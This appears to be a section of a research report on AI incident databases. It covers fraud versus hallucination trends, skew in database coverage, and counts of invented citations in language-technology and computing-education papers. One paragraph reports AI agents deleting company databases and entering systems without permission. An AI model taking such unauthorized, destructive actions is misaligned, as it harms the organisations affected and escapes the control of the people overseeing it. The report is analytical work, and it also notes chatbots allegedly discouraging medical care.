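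AI's role is also often unclear. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, because people who see a scam know which social network they saw it on but not which tool made it. Atherton's titles often include the word "purported" for the same reason.

The second row of the table is the closest match to overtrusted text, but the match is loose. It includes a college's AI name-reading system that skipped graduates at a ceremony, and a Canadian politician who read a chatbot's leftover instructions aloud in a speech. Measuring overtrust by this row alone would also miss cases grouped elsewhere. The invented football match in Birmingham, as clear a case of overtrust as any, is in a group about policing. The group on chatbot harm includes a Florida pastor whom ChatGPT allegedly discouraged from getting medical care before a blood clot reached his lungs.

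The chatbot group includes several deaths like those in the lawsuits against OpenAI, but also cases in which attackers allegedly used ChatGPT to plan violence. The latter hardly count as overtrust, because those users wanted harmful help and got it.

AI agents carry out tasks in other software instead of only answering questions. In 2026, some of them deleted company databases or broke into systems they had no permission to enter. These were failures of authorization rather than belief, because an agent could take an unapproved action whether or not anyone believed a false statement. Several cases from late July came too late for the latest batch, so the next one will probably contain more of them.

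### Did harm move away from overtrusted text?

The longer series provides the best evidence of a shift. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period. Tools that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents. Booth also reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while malicious uses had grown eightfold since 2022.

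The shift from AI mistakes to human misuse of AI mainly reflects scams overtaking car crashes and wrongful arrests in the database. Most of the early mistakes had nothing to do with text. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often. Since then, deepfake video incidents have outnumbered those from all three combined. Harm can't have moved away from chatbots between 2021 and 2025, because hardly anyone was using them in 2021.

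If overtrusted text accounts for a smaller share of the entries than expected, other kinds of incident may have grown faster, journalists may have stopped reporting familiar errors, or the errors may have become rarer.

Other kinds of incidents certainly grew, and that alone can reduce a category's share. If false text accounts for 30 of 100 incidents one year and 70 of 350 a few years later, its share falls from 30% to 20% even though the number more than doubles. In the most recent batches, formal-record failures rose from about 7% of new entries to 9% and then 13%, while fraud fell from about 26% to 20% and then 18%. These changes mean little, because Atherton was catching up on old cases, but they don't fit the idea that fraud is steadily replacing other kinds of incidents.

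The fall in misinformation reports in 2025 is harder to explain this way, because Booth describes a drop in the number of reports, not just in their share. Some of the drop may come from how the reports were counted. His overall figures for 2025 stop in October, so if the breakdown does too, it compares ten months with a full year. The breakdown also relies on a language model to classify reports as misinformation.

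Nobody has measured whether journalists have grown tired of hallucinations. Atherton told Booth that present harms must not become "part of the background noise", but this is a worry rather than a finding. The general database is, however, missing many court cases. Of the 19 formal-record failures it added between May and July 2026, 11 concern courts or tribunals, and ten of those date from before May. In the same three months, Charlotin's specialised database of court decisions grew by about five a day, or roughly 460 in total. The general database therefore added about one court case for every 40 added to Charlotin's.

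If Atherton had added all 460, formal-record failures would have been nearly four fifths of the batch instead of 13%, and fraud would have been under 5%. A complete list of deepfake scams would raise fraud's share again, probably by a lot. The shares depend on what editors have time to add and what newspapers find interesting. Several of the 11 cases involve famous names, such as the law firms Sullivan & Cromwell and Boies Schiller, the Church of Scientology, or the Trump administration. An ordinary fake citation, which was international news in 2023, no longer gets much attention.

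The remaining possibility, that the errors became rarer, has the least support. Models make fewer mistakes on some tasks, but court decisions about invented citations and newsrooms caught with invented quotations both rose steeply in number. Standard tests don't show a clear fall in errors either. Stanford HAI reports a leaderboard that measures how often models add false information when they summarise news articles. The top models did so between 1.8% and 5.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% to 2.9% a year earlier. The two lists contain different models, so the higher rates don't prove that models got worse, but they don't show that the problem was disappearing either.

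New kinds of harm, above all fraud, were added to the harm from overtrusted AI. The general databases record too little harm from overtrust to show whether it is shrinking, so they don't support the conclusion that failures shifted elsewhere.

### Invented references in research papers

Incident databases depend on someone complaining, but in academic publishing all the papers from a conference are available, so researchers can check every one.

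*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) did this for ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. Many of the people who build and study language models publish there, so the researchers who publish and review there should be among those most aware of hallucination.

The team collected all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 conferences, including workshops, and extracted over 740,000 references. They then used software to compare the cited titles with large databases of publications. They concentrated on references to papers from these conferences or from a large online archive, where a real paper should be easy to find. The software flagged a reference if no title in the databases was at least 90% similar. The researchers checked the 4,104 flagged references, found in 2,950 papers, by hand. They counted a reference as invented if they could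 find no such work, or if the closest match differed in at least two important details, such as the authors and the venue.

They found 295 papers with at least one invented reference.

| Conference | Papers | With an invented reference | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2024 | 1,561 | 2 | 0.1% |
| ACL 2024 | 2,721 | 7 | 0.3% |
| EMNLP 2024 | 2,954 | 11 | 0.4% |
| NAACL 2025 | 1,929 | 35 | 1.8% |
| ACL 2025 | 4,510 | 86 | 1.9% |
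| EMNLP 2025 | 4,167 | 154 | 3.7% |

The rows are in date order, and the rate rises with each conference. EMNLP 2025 accounts for just over half of the 295 papers.

The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, nearly 14 times as many. Because the total number of papers is known, this growth can be split into two causes. The conferences published about 1.5 times as many papers, and the share of papers affected rose about 9.4 times, from 0.28% to 2.59%. Doing the same for court cases would require knowing the total number of filings.

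Better detection can't explain the rise either, since the team searched both years the same way. The true rates are probably higher, because the software checked only certain references. ABP Live cited nearly the same figures from *Nature* for academic papers. If those figures come from this scan, they describe one field, not academic publishing in general.

Sakai and colleagues warn that an invented reference doesn't prove that a paper's authors used a chatbot, because they may have copied it from a search engine or reference manager that already contained the error. That is a good reason not to punish authors automatically, but it works less well as an explanation of the whole increase. People were copying references carelessly long before 2025, and some of the errors now in those sources presumably came from chatbots too.

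Peer review did not catch these fake references. At EMNLP 2025, 105 of the 154 affected papers were in the main programme or its companion volume rather than the workshops. The software had flagged only one or two references in about two thirds of the 295 papers, so the fakes were mixed in with dozens of real ones. A reviewer would have to know the literature very well or look up every reference to find them.

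*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) is a smaller study that looked for invented references in research on how to teach computing. Four researchers, including Paul Denny, had warned in a 2023 conference talk that such references would start to appear in their field. Unlike most of the early warnings, this one named something that people could count.

Their software checked 113,588 references from papers published since 2021 and flagged 464 as suspect. After checking these by hand, the team counted 30 as invented, in 14 papers that all date from 2025 or early 2026. Thirteen were invented entirely. The other 17 attached a real title to at least some wrong authors, so they would look genuine in a quick search for the title.

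At the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Denny and colleagues report that 2.3% of the 2026 proceedings papers contained them, but they don't give the total number of papers for 2025, so the rates can't be compared. The number of affected papers rose only from three to seven, which could easily be chance. The absence of any confirmed case between 2021 and 2024 is better evidence that something new had begun.

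Denny and colleagues also describe a far larger study by Zhao and colleagues, which covered 111 million references. Because that was too many to check by hand, the researchers measured how many references had no match in the years before language models, when the causes were typing errors and gaps in the databases, and treated the later excess as hallucination. They estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. The method separates new errors from the ones people have always made, but it can't be used to tell whether any particular reference is fake.

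For research papers, the verdict on the warning that false text would slip past people who should catch it is "grew". This verdict is based on rates from a full search rather than a list of complaints. The studies don't show how much harm followed, which could be serious if, for example, a review of medical treatments counted an invented trial.

### The same search in courts and hospitals

This method would suit court filings well, because a cited case, like a cited paper, either exists or doesn't. Researchers could extend the random check of recent briefs to every year since 2021 and compare the rates of invented cases before and after ChatGPT's release. If briefs had the same rates as the language papers, a sample of 2,000 from each year would include about 6 with an invented case in 2024 and 52 in 2025, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

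Such a sample would show whether the plateau in Charlotin's database is real and give separate error rates for lawyers and for people representing themselves. Researchers could also measure the share of fake citations that go undetected by reading the rest of the case file for each one to see whether the other side or the judge noticed. The sample would not show how often filings misrepresent real cases.

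Hospital notes are much harder to check. No public database can confirm whether a patient said she was allergic to aspirin, so a search of the notes alone would miss most false statements. It could still find contradictions, such as a drug that no doctor prescribed or a disease that appears in only one note in the patient's file.

Doctors produced contradictions like these before AI scribes existed, so researchers would need to subtract the earlier rate, as Zhao and colleagues did with references. The excess would be a minimum estimate of the scribe errors that remain in records after doctors approve the notes. A hospital could run the search inside its own system without showing patients' records to outsiders.
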